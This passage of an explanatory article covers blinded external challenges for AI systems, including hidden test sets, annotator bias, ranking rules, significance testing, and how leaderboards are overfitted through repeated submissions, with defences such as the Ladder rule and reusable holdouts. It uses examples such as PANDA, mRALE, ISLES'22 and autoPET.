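# Blinded external challenges for AI systems: hidden reference data and the limits set by human disagreement

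## What a blinded external challenge is

In a blinded external challenge, an independent body scores systems that other people built, using the same cases and rules for each, while the builders cannot see the correct answers. Researchers have long used this design to compare search engines, programs that predict protein shapes and software that reads medical scans. It suits any AI system whose output can be compared with a known or agreed answer.

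### A small challenge from start to finish

Suppose a patients' association wants to know which AI systems best recognise dangerous medical advice in chatbot replies. The association is the *organiser*, which holds the test data, runs the scoring and publishes the results. It collects 1,000 replies and asks three nurses, each working alone, to mark every reply as dangerous or acceptable. The nurses are the *annotators*, the people who label cases. When they disagree, the association uses the majority's label. Each reply then has one consensus label, called the *reference label*, against which the association will score every system.

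Six teams sign up as *submitters*. The association picks 700 replies at random and sends them to the teams with their labels. Each team uses most of these as *training data*, which its system learns from, and keeps back perhaps 100 as *validation data*, which it uses to compare versions of the system and choose one. The association keeps the other 300 replies as *test data*. Because the teams see neither these replies nor their labels, the 300 form a *hidden test set*. Some organisers hand out the test inputs and withhold only the labels, and the set still counts as hidden. On the closing date, each team submits its finished software, packaged to run on the association's computers. The association runs each system once. The best system matches the reference label on 261 of the 300 replies, or 87%, and the runner-up on 255, or 85%.

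The validation data cannot replace the test data, even though both come from the same collection. A team that tries forty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck on those 100 replies. The score on the 300 hidden replies is free of that luck as long as nobody has used those replies to choose anything.

The reference label can also differ from the truth. Suppose one reply recommends a dose of painkiller that is safe for most adults but dangerous for the user, who mentioned a liver disease earlier. Two of the three nurses miss this, so the reference label is "acceptable", and a system loses a point for flagging the reply but gains one for making the nurses' mistake. The winner's 87% therefore measures how often it agreed with the majority of three nurses, which reflects how often it was correct only to the extent that the nurses were right.

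Real challenges follow much the same course. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* describes a 2018 contest in segmentation (marking which parts of a scan belong to a given organ or other structure). The organisers had ten data sets. In the first phase, for development, they released labelled training images from seven of them, and the teams used these to build their algorithms.

### Who is blind to what

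Blinding a specific party means withholding information from it that could bias its work. A challenge can blind its submitters, annotators or scorers, and it may well blind only one of these groups.

Most people take blinding to mean hiding the labels from the submitters. This stops a team from copying the answers or, more innocently, adjusting its system until its errors on the test cases go away. Withholding labels offers less protection if the teams have the test inputs. In the invented challenge, a team with the 300 replies could pay a doctor to label them. Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues point out in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* that participants in medical-imaging challenges often do have the test images, and could correct their system's output by hand or tune the system to those images. They suggest that organisers keep the test data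 private and have teams submit their algorithms, or release more test cases than they will score and keep secret which ones count.

Annotators need to be blinded to the systems' outputs, because people lean towards an answer they have already been shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect. They took 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York and had five crowdworkers label each excerpt with the themes it touched on, keeping a theme if at least three of the five chose it. One group of workers saw only the excerpt. Other groups also saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form. Including further runs with a second model and a second set of conversations, the experiment covered 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations.

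The workers adopted many of the suggestions. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since workers with suggestions did not fail the basic comprehension questions significantly more often than workers without. GPT-4 may have helped people notice themes they would have missed, which would make the assisted labels better, and nobody can rule that out with material this subjective. But a challenge compares systems, and a system whose suggestions shaped the labels has an advantage over rivals whose suggestions did not.

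Scorers may also need to be blinded to who submitted what. This matters most when scoring takes judgement, for instance when an expert grades free-text answers. Names don't affect the result when a program compares outputs with labels, but people still decide what to do about a late entry or a crashed run, and sometimes which formula produces the ranking. Roughly 40% of the organisers Reinke and colleagues asked had not published their complete ranking scheme before the challenge. Organisers can have good reasons to withhold it, such as keeping teams from tailoring a system to the formula, but withholding it also leaves an organiser who has seen the scores free to pick a formula under which a competitor loses.

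### Why outsiders do the scoring

A developer could in principle do all of this in-house by setting data aside, getting labels from people who have not seen the system, and scoring the system only once. The case for having someone else do it rests on what happens when developers score their own systems.

*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) surveyed 57 computational biology papers in which researchers compared their own method with other people's. Journals and referees demand such comparisons, so researchers who want to publish have to judge their own work. None of the 57 papers presented a method that was good but not the best. Forty of them used only one or two measures of performance, and in 32 of those the authors' method came first on everything they assessed. The same was true of only 7 of the 17 papers that used three or more measures. Norel and colleagues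 infer that much of the bias is selective reporting, in which authors show the areas where their method does well, sometimes without noticing. They also found nine papers with an independent assessment, and only four of those described a top performer, though nine papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

*The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, gives a small example of the same phenomenon. At a genomics meeting, speaker after speaker presented a new program for matching short stretches of DNA to a reference sequence. Every table ranked the speaker's own program first and Bowtie, an existing program by someone else, second. The blogger could conclude only that Bowtie was the best.

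A high win rate for authors' own methods does not by itself prove bias, because new methods ought to be better than old ones and researchers tend to drop ideas that fail. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by comparing results for the same pairs of methods from two sources, the papers that introduced the newer method and later papers by people with no stake in either. The methods all clean up raw data from one type of DNA microarray. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced it, but 64.3% of 77 comparisons in the neutral papers, with ties counted as half. The new methods were therefore better on average, but their authors overstated the advantage by a wide margin.

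This is stronger evidence than the 2011 survey, although it covers one narrow class of methods and Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically. They add that the person who extracted the results was not blinded. He knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be optimistic, which may have influenced how he read ambiguous graphs. Their account of the causes shows why honesty does not fully prevent authors from favouring their own methods. An author looks for a bug when his own method does badly but accepts a bad result for a rival's method. He also knows the settings of his own method better.

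When researchers test their own systems, an apparent improvement can also be due to chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the main conference on computing with medical images. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods. The median margin was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. For each paper, the researchers estimated the probability that the top method was not really better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. They had to assume how often two systems succeed on the same images, since the papers did not report it, but the result held when they varied the assumption.

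Outside scoring doesn't reduce the effect of chance unless the organiser also uses a large test set. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that establishing a gain of 0.01 in accuracy takes at least about 4,000 test images, eight times the usual 500. The winner of the invented challenge led by six replies out of 300, and the association would be rash to give that lead much weight.

Organisers have interests too. DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical challenges, presents challenges on its *About DREAM* page as a successful answer to the self-assessment trap. Its founder, Gustavo Stolovitzky, is one of the three people who described the trap. The neutral comparisons by Buchka and colleagues support him on this point, so it does not rest on his word. A more practical worry is that organisers who enter their own challenge hold the answers. Reinke and colleagues recommend that organisers and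 members of their institutes be ineligible for awards and that, if they take part, they do so openly.

### From search engines to proteins and scans

Shared tests of this kind are older than modern machine learning. Researchers in text retrieval have evaluated systems systematically since the 1960s, and in 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began organising regular evaluations through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The institute hands out documents and queries, participants return ranked lists, and assessors judge which of the documents near the top of those lists are relevant. Because assessors create the labels for new queries after the submissions, no participant can have seen those labels beforehand.

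Protein research developed a similar arrangement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers try to predict the shape from the sequence. John Moult and others set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, and it has run every other year since. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure tell the organisers first. The organisers release only the sequence, and research groups submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then evaluate the predictions blindly with standard measures, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*.

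One widely used measure, the global distance test, lays the predicted shape over the measured one and counts how many amino acids land close to their proper place:

$$\mathrm{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_n$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $n$ ångströms of their measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction that places 40% of them within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and 96% within eight scores 69.

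A hidden reference need not be human opinion. In protein structure prediction, it is a laboratory measurement. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* lists how laboratories obtained the structures for the 2022 round. Of the 93 targets that the assessors scored, X-ray crystallography supplied 62, electron microscopy of frozen samples 27 and nuclear magnetic resonance 4. Measurements also have errors, but these do not come from people reading the same case differently. The organisers released five more targets but cancelled them because no structure was ready in time. The answers to those five did not exist when the teams were predicting, so they could not have leaked. Hidden structures also made the breakthrough of AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system from the company DeepMind, more convincing in the fourteenth round, because the system could not have looked up structures that no public database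 held.

In medical imaging, researchers long tested new methods on their own private data, which made fair comparison impossible. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) traces the first known remedy to 1997, when Jay West, J. Michael Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared methods for aligning brain images of different types and withheld the correct alignments from participants until all results were in. Some years later, the ImageCLEF campaign applied methods from text retrieval to medical images. MICCAI held its first "grand challenge" in Brisbane in 2007, and by 2016 it had hosted 75 challenges with a total of 275 tasks, each with its own test.

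Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 biomedical challenges, at MICCAI and elsewhere, with 549 tasks. Most were segmentation tasks, where the reference usually comes from people drawing outlines on images. For 66% of the tasks, the organisers did not describe how the annotators had made the reference labels. For 45% of the tasks with several annotators, they did not say how they had combined the annotators' answers.

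### Two questions about any result

A test may not be truly unseen even if the organiser keeps the labels secret. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the rules for 85% of the tasks they reviewed did not say whether teams could add outside data to the training set, and such data may contain the test cases or near copies of them. Secrecy also weakens the longer a challenge stays open. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* remained open after the conference and had received more than 500 submissions by May 2021. Each score returned to a team reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a team that can resubmit without limit can tune its system to them without ever seeing one.

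Keeping the labels secret does not make them more accurate. When a label is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as an error, which limits the score that even a perfectly correct system could expect. Wrong labels can also raise the score of a system that makes the same mistakes as the annotators. To judge the 87% in the invented challenge, a reader would want to know how often the three nurses disagreed, and whether they disagreed because some of them made mistakes or because the replies had more than one reasonable reading.

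## How submissions are run, scored and ranked

To score a system, an organiser needs its answers to the hidden test cases. Under *prediction upload*, the organiser hands out the inputs, and each team runs its own system on them and sends back a file of answers. Under *container submission*, the team sends the system itself, and the organiser runs it on inputs that the team never sees. A container, usually built with Docker, is a software package that holds the program, the trained model and the libraries they depend on, so that the system runs the same way on another computer.

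### Sending answers or sending software

With prediction upload, the organiser needs little more than a website and a scoring script, and teams can use any hardware for as long as they like. But a team that has the test inputs can cheat, and the organiser, who receives only the answers, cannot confirm that the system described in the entry produced them. If the organiser later wants to try the same system on patients from another hospital, they have to ask the team for a new file of predictions.

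Containers keep the inputs private if the organiser cuts the software's network connection and withholds its logs. But the team has to give its system to the organiser. An academic group may not mind, but a company whose model is its main asset may well refuse unless the organiser can offer something like a secure enclave (hardware that runs a computation in encrypted memory and proves which software it is running). The organiser also has to pay for the computing and handle crashes. Maier-Hein and colleagues still recommend containers, or contests held on site, because both make cheating harder.

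In the 2023 mRALE challenge, the organisers managed this in stages. Teams built software to rate the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025, *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*). The rating, mRALE, runs from 0 to 24. A radiologist scores each lung for how much of it the disease affects (0 to 4) and how dense the affected area looks (1 to 3), multiplies the two numbers and adds the results for both lungs.

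The organisers released labels for 2,079 public X-rays in April. While teams trained their systems, they could submit trial containers, which the organisers ran on 12 practice cases to catch packaging mistakes early. In June, the organisers began running containers on 197 unreleased validation X-rays and posting the scores on a leaderboard. In the first ten days of July, each participant could submit up to three final algorithms. The organisers ran these on 814 other unreleased X-rays and withheld all the scores until the challenge had closed. They counted only each participant's best result.

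Teams could tune their systems to the June scores, but the final ranking used different X-rays. The organisers matched the two sets on severity and patient demographics so that the June scores would be a fair guide to the final ones, which meant discarding 256 X-rays that three radiologists had already rated. The best-of-three rule is a small weakness because a participant who enters three similar algorithms gets three chances at a lucky score. Armato and colleagues acknowledge that running everyone's software added to their computing burden, but they consider the extra work justified because no participant could train on the test cases.

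ISLES'22, a 2022 challenge in outlining stroke damage on brain scans, was stricter and allowed each team only one final submission. *DeepISLES* (de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams had six weeks to work with 250 labelled scans. Teams could then check that their containers ran on the organisers' servers, but only with a few of the training scans, so the check revealed nothing about the test. The organisers ran the final submissions on 150 hidden scans, 50 of which came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Twenty teams used this trial run, 15 made a final submission and 12 of those met the conditions for taking part.

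If each team may submit only once, no team can use a test score to improve its system. But a bug that appears only on an unusual scan can ruin a good entry, and the team cannot fix it and resubmit.

### The PANDA challenge

An organiser who has the submitted software can do more than compute one set of scores. PANDA, a challenge in grading prostate cancer, used the software unusually fully. Pathologists grade the disease by examining the structure of tissue samples (biopsies) and putting each cancerous sample into one of five grade groups. The grade helps doctors to plan treatment, but pathologists often disagree about it. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems built for a competition would also work on biopsies from other laboratories. They preregistered the study by filing a dated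 plan of its design in advance.

They measured agreement with *quadratically weighted kappa*, which corrects for chance and penalises large errors more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases with system grade $i$ and reference grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance if the system and reference grades kept their observed frequencies but were independent of each other. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the grade difference is squared, an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one.

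The organisers divided 12,625 biopsies into five sets. The last column gives the average agreement between the 15 finalist systems and the prostate pathology specialists who set the reference labels.

| Set | Biopsies | Origin | What teams received | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 10,616 | One Dutch and one Swedish centre | Images and labels | – |
| Tuning | 393 | The same two centres | Scores during the competition | – |
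| Internal | 545 | The same two centres | Final ranking after the close | 0.931 (0.918–0.944) |
| US external | 741 | Two laboratories and a hospital | Nothing in advance | 0.862 (0.840–0.884) |
| European external | 330 | A Stockholm hospital | Nothing in advance | 0.868 (0.835–0.900) |

The competition ran from April to July 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and drew 1,010 teams with 1,290 developers. They submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms. Each version had to finish within six hours on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Such a limit contains the organiser's costs but also excludes large systems. Kaggle ran every version on both the tuning set and the internal set, producing more than 32 million predictions, and returned only the tuning score. The organisers could therefore see whether teams were improving at the task or only on the tuning set.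 Many teams reached tuning scores between 0.80 and 0.90 and did about as well on the internal set. At the close, each team chose two versions and was ranked by the one that scored higher on the internal set.

For the second stage, 33 teams applied and the organisers selected 15 based on the teams' internal scores and method descriptions. The organisers first re-ran each team's software on the old sets, using two separate computing systems, to confirm that it reproduced the competition scores and had not been altered since. If a system's output varied between runs, they averaged five runs. They ran the systems on the external biopsies only after these checks.

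The internal result of 0.931 is somewhat inflated, because the organisers chose the 15 systems partly for their scores on those same 545 biopsies. The external results are free of that selection, but they are also lower because the systems did worse on unfamiliar material. A representative system correctly classified 92.9% of the benign biopsies in the internal set but only 75.2% in the US set, where it often mistook benign tissue for low-grade cancer. Bulten and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and external data. Different grading customs are an unlikely cause, since European and North American specialists agreed closely when they graded each other's cases.

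The US external result is more convincing than the European one. Six specialists from six institutions labelled the US set, with two grading each biopsy and a third deciding when they disagreed. The European set was labelled by a single specialist, who had also labelled the Swedish training data. Part of the systems' 0.868 on that set could therefore come from having learned his grading habits. Bulten and colleagues acknowledge this risk and respond that his grades agreed well with those of other specialists on the internal set.

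They also compared the systems with general pathologists. On 70 of the Dutch internal cases, the systems' average kappa was 0.876 (0.797–0.927), against 0.765 (0.645–0.852) for 13 pathologists from eight countries. On 237 of the US cases, the systems averaged 0.828 (0.781–0.869) and 20 US pathologists averaged 0.820 (0.760–0.865), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two groups made different errors. The systems missed an average of 1.9% of the cancers in the US cases, and the pathologists missed 7.3%. A representative system raised a false alarm on 25% of benign biopsies, and a representative pathologist on 5%. The nearly equal kappas are of little help to a clinic that wants to screen out benign samples or to one that wants a final diagnosis, because the two would weigh these errors differently.

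### From case scores to a ranking

Organisers therefore have to decide which errors matter before they can rank anyone. In segmentation, most of them use the Dice score, which measures how far the system's outline overlaps the reference outline:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

The Dice score is $2|P \cap R| / (|P| + |R|)$, where $P$ is the area the system marked and $R$ is the reference area. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a scan shows one stroke lesion of 100 pixels and another of 2 pixels, and a system outlines the first perfectly but misses the second. Its Dice score is 200/202, or 0.99. An F1 score that counts whole lesions is only 0.67, because the system found one of the two.

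ISLES'22 used both of these metrics, along with the errors in total lesion volume and lesion count. The winning team, SEALS, led on the two lesion-detection metrics, and the runner-up, NVAUTO, led on Dice and volume. A hospital that mainly needs to know how much brain tissue a stroke has damaged might reasonably have preferred NVAUTO.

The organiser also has to combine the scores from many cases. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, describe the common procedures. In *aggregate-then-rank*, the organiser averages each system's scores over all cases and ranks the averages. In *rank-then-aggregate*, the organiser ranks the systems on every case and then averages the ranks. A third procedure compares the systems in pairs and ranks them by how many others they beat by a statistically significant margin.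 An invented contest with three scans is enough to make the first two disagree:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Mean Dice | Median Dice | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| System Y | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.67 |

Y wins on the mean because X failed badly on one scan. X wins on the median and the mean rank because it was slightly better on the other two. Suppose X's team sees that scan 3 went wrong and submits nothing for it. If the organiser averages only the results it receives, X's mean rises to 0.89 and X wins. If a missing answer counts as zero, X's mean falls to 0.59.

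Teams can use the same tactic in real challenges. Maier-Hein and colleagues re-analysed 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, ranking by mean Dice and ignoring missing results. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. In their wider review, 82% of the 549 tasks gave no rule for missing results. Prediction upload makes the tactic easy, since teams can look at their outputs and leave some out. With a container, a team would have to program the system to withhold doubtful answers on unseen cases. A fixed penalty for missing results removes the incentive to withhold them.

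The exact version of a metric can matter just as much. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most, so a single stray mark can distort it. A common variant ignores the most distant 5% of points. In one of the 2015 tasks, the algorithm ranked last of ten under the original version came first under the variant. Switching annotators could also change the ranking. Four tasks had reference outlines from more than one person, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. The ranking changed in 15% of these comparisons under Dice, 46% under the Hausdorff distance and 62% under its variant. Four tasks are too few for these percentages to be precise, but they are enough to show that the problem occurs.

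Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings were more stable when organisers used means instead of medians and averaged scores before ranking. But stability alone is a poor reason to choose a rule, since a mean may be stable because a few extreme cases always determine it.

*AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the second autoPET challenge, in which a quarter of the test scans largely determined the ranking for false alarms. Seventeen teams submitted containers that outline tumours on PET/CT scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. All the training scans came from one hospital and used one tracer, but 50 of the 200 hidden test scans used another, which also collects in healthy organs the systems had not learned to ignore. On those 50, the median team wrongly marked an average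 of 630 millilitres of tissue per scan, compared with 22 millilitres on the next-worst group of scans. The team Blackbean had the highest Dice score on the leaderboard, 0.520, but came second overall because of its false alarms, behind BAMF Health, which scored 0.504.

### How secure first place is

Even with a sensible rule, a ranking depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. The challenges Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed had a median of only 20 test cases per task. In one 2015 task, 67% of the losing teams could have ranked first if a single case had been removed.

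Wiesenfarth and colleagues recommend measuring this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. For a test set of 50 cases, the organiser draws 50 at random, returning each before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The organiser ranks the systems on this set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The spread of a system's ranks shows how much its place depends on the choice of cases. When Maier-Hein and colleagues did this for the 2015 tasks, first place was stable in 21% of them under Dice, 11% under the Hausdorff distance and 9% under its variant.

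Wiesenfarth and colleagues showed why a ranking alone is not enough by simulating two challenges that put five algorithms in the same order. Each algorithm was clearly better than the next in the first challenge, while all the scores in the second were drawn from the same distribution, so its order was due to chance. They then applied the bootstrap to two tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, with 19 algorithms. The ranking was clear for the task with many cases, but for the task with ten cases, one algorithm's 95% interval stretched from fourth to thirteenth place. They warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable with so few cases, because ten scans may not represent the population well.

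The autoPET organisers used the same method and found no dominant team. BAMF Health's median rank across the 1,000 samples was about five, its range of ranks overlapped with those of several rivals, and the order changed again under other ranking rules. The test was blind and the organisers ran all the software themselves, but 200 varied scans were too few to show which of the leading systems was best.

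### Comparing two systems on the same cases

To judge whether one system beats another, the organiser can compare their answers case by case, since both answered the same cases. Suppose systems A and B each classify 400 test cases. A gets 360 right (90%) and B gets 352 (88%). Both are right on 340 cases and both are wrong on 28. Only A is right on another 20, and only B is right on the remaining 12.

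The 368 cases on which both systems succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference between them. A's lead of eight comes entirely from the other 32. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of cases that only A or only B gets right, and $n$ is the number of all cases, the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(n_A+n_B)-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{32-\frac{64}{400}} \approx 0.014$$

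The lead is therefore 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to 4.8 points. The interval includes zero, so the test does not show which system is better. The 20 to 12 split is also consistent with chance. If A and B were equally good, each of the 32 cases would be equally likely to favour either, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

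The totals alone could not have shown whether A's lead was due to chance. If A had been right on every case that B got right, plus eight more, the scores would still be 360 and 352, but the standard error would be 0.7 points, and a split of eight to nil would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two systems had never failed on the same case, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Readers can make this calculation if the organiser publishes a list of which cases each system got right, but not from the percentages alone.

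In the mRALE challenge, the winner's kappa was 0.885 (0.862–0.904) and the runner-up's was 0.875 (0.854–0.895). The organisers found that this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.12). The third-placed algorithm, at 0.869 (0.846–0.889), was significantly worse than the winner, even though their intervals overlap substantially. This can happen because the interval for a single score includes variation from which cases happened to be selected, hard or easy, and that variation largely cancels when two systems answer the same cases.

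With nine algorithms, the organisers had to test eight of them against the winner, and each extra test raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. They used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance as the number of tests grows. They also tested whether the top two were equivalent, meaning that their kappas differed by less than 0.01, but they had too little data to establish either a difference or a tie. The rules did not require a significant lead, so first place still earned $15,000 and second place $8,000.

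Many leads in published research are no firmer than this. Christodoulou and colleagues examined conference papers and calculated the probability that the top method was really no better than the runner-up, given its lead. That probability was more than 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. It differs from a p-value, which is the chance of seeing such a large lead if the top method were no better. For A and B, a simple version of their approach gives a probability of about 8%.

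That approach starts by assuming that a new method is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. This could be too harsh, since newer methods won more often than they lost even in the neutral comparisons that Buchka and colleagues collected. But researchers often try several versions and report the best, which makes a published lead less trustworthy than the calculation assumes. Neither objection makes much difference for the many papers above 30%.

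The usual remedy is more test cases. If A and B kept the same rates of success and disagreement, it would take about 770 cases to distinguish the 2-point gap between them from zero. A 1-point gap would take around 3,100, similar in scale to the 4,000 that Christodoulou and colleagues calculate for classification. Segmentation needs fewer because each image provides a graded score based on thousands of pixels instead of a single right or wrong answer. The same researchers still estimate that showing a gain of 0.01 in Dice takes about ten times the usual 62 test images. These figures account only for chance variation in which cases are drawn, and a larger test set does not correct systematic errors in the reference labels.

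### What organisers should report

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know how the organiser produced it. Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 facts that a full account of a challenge should contain and found that the typical task reported 64% of them. The method of computing ranks was available for 36% of tasks, and information on statistical tests for 6%. According to the published version of their study, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, two observers independently recorded each challenge's details and consulted a third when they could not agree.

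Reporting improved quickly when the MICCAI conference required anyone proposing a challenge for its 2018 meeting to supply at least 90% of a shorter list of 40 facts. The median proposal supplied all of them, while earlier tasks had reported a median of 53%. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein and Jannin, 2019) then presented a reporting guideline for challenges in biomedical image analysis and encouraged organisers to submit its checklist with their papers. The reports on ISLES'22 and autoPET both follow the guideline.

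A complete report can still describe a ranking rule that the organiser picked after seeing the scores. A dated plan guards against this because readers can compare it with the final report and see whether the metric, the treatment of missing results or the ranking method changed. PANDA's organisers preregistered their design, and those of ISLES'22 published theirs several weeks before releasing any data.

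## How a hidden test set loses its value

Researchers call it *adaptive reuse* when a team submits repeatedly to the same hidden test set and lets earlier scores shape its next entry. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a team that keeps every change that raised its score and drops every change that lowered it will gradually fit its system to those particular cases.

### A high score from random answers

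*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team with no skill at a task could climb a leaderboard by guessing. In a slightly stronger version of this attack, the team could toss a coin for each answer on a test of 10,000 yes/no cases, submit the answers, and do this 400 times. The scores would average 50%, but luck would typically move each one up or down by about half a percentage point.

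The team then reverses all the answers in every set that scored below half, so that a set with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%. It now has 400 sets that are right 50.4% of the time on average, and it takes the majority answer for each case. On any one case, an average of 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls more than 1.6 votes, or 0.16 standard deviations, below that average, which happens about 44% of the time. The measured score is therefore about 56%. On new cases the team is still guessing at random, and its accuracy is 50%.

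For $k$ submissions and $n$ cases, the general approximation is

$$\text{measured score} \approx \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$, and 0.8 is the average distance of such a draw from zero. Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them, which wastes half the information and would give about 54.5% in this example. They prove that the attacker's advantage grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

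The attack is strong because it combines the scores. A team that only kept the luckiest of its 400 random entries would score about 51.5%. Under the formula, only the ratio of submissions to cases matters, so small tests are much easier to exploit. Twelve random submissions are enough to reach 56% on 300 cases, and would yield more than 70% on 20 cases, the median size in the biomedical challenges that Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed.

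### Limiting what the scores reveal

The simplest defence is to cap the number of submissions. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon allowed each team one a day in its first phase, so the 400 random entries would take a team more than a year. But a cap works only if each team has one account. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* reports that some teams opened several to test their methods more often than the rules allowed. The organisers noticed suspiciously similar results from certain accounts and disqualified the teams they caught. The website that hosted the challenge has since added identity checks and fraud detection. Container submission would not have solved this problem, because a team can send containers from two accounts as easily as it can send predictions.

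Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule limits what a team learns from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise it shows the old best again. A team therefore learns nothing from most random entries. Each new best is harder to beat than the last, so the number of informative scores grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For real contests, Blum and Hardt recommend setting the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best on the same cases.

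They tested this version on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard. The attacker's score rose quickly with the number of submissions under Kaggle's scoring rule, which returned every score to five decimal places. Under the Ladder, it rose no more than expected from picking the best of that many random entries. They also applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the Ladder would have affected honest teams very little.

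Later work found gaps in the rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an attacker can defeat it by opening a new account for every submission, because an account's first score is always a new best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works from a single account. When an entry sets a new best, the leaderboard reveals its score, so the attacker knows which change caused the improvement and can build on it. On shuffled labels, where no real skill is possible, this attack picked out ten features that matched the labels by chance.

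Adding random noise to the scores helps. In experiments in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. With 10,000 cases, however, that standard deviation is 3 percentage points, more than the gap between many rival systems. An organiser could accept this much noise on a practice leaderboard but would not want it in the final ranking.

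The *reusable holdout* adds noise more selectively. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) set out the theory it grew from. The method suits a researcher who has training data and wants to query a hidden set many times. A program compares the model's results on the training data and the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with some noise added. The researcher therefore learns about the hidden set mostly when a model has overfitted the training data, and after enough of these noisy results the organiser has to replace the set.

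Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method using a test set of $n$ cases stays accurate for many more than $n^2$ questions if each can depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit by guaranteeing accuracy only for the best score so far. This guarantee is still weak for small tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that it takes about a million cases to guarantee an error of no more than 0.01, though nobody had found an efficient attack that did as much damage as the guarantee allows.

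Organisers can avoid most of this by keeping a second hidden set and returning no scores on it until the contest is over. Kaggle ranks teams this way, and the PANDA and mRALE organisers did too. The guessing team, with 56% on the leaderboard, would score 50% on the second set. The leaderboard may still mislead teams during the contest, but it doesn't decide who wins. The second set is fresh only once, however, because if the organisers use it again the next year, teams will already have chosen their methods based on the first year's results.

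### How much harm reuse does in practice

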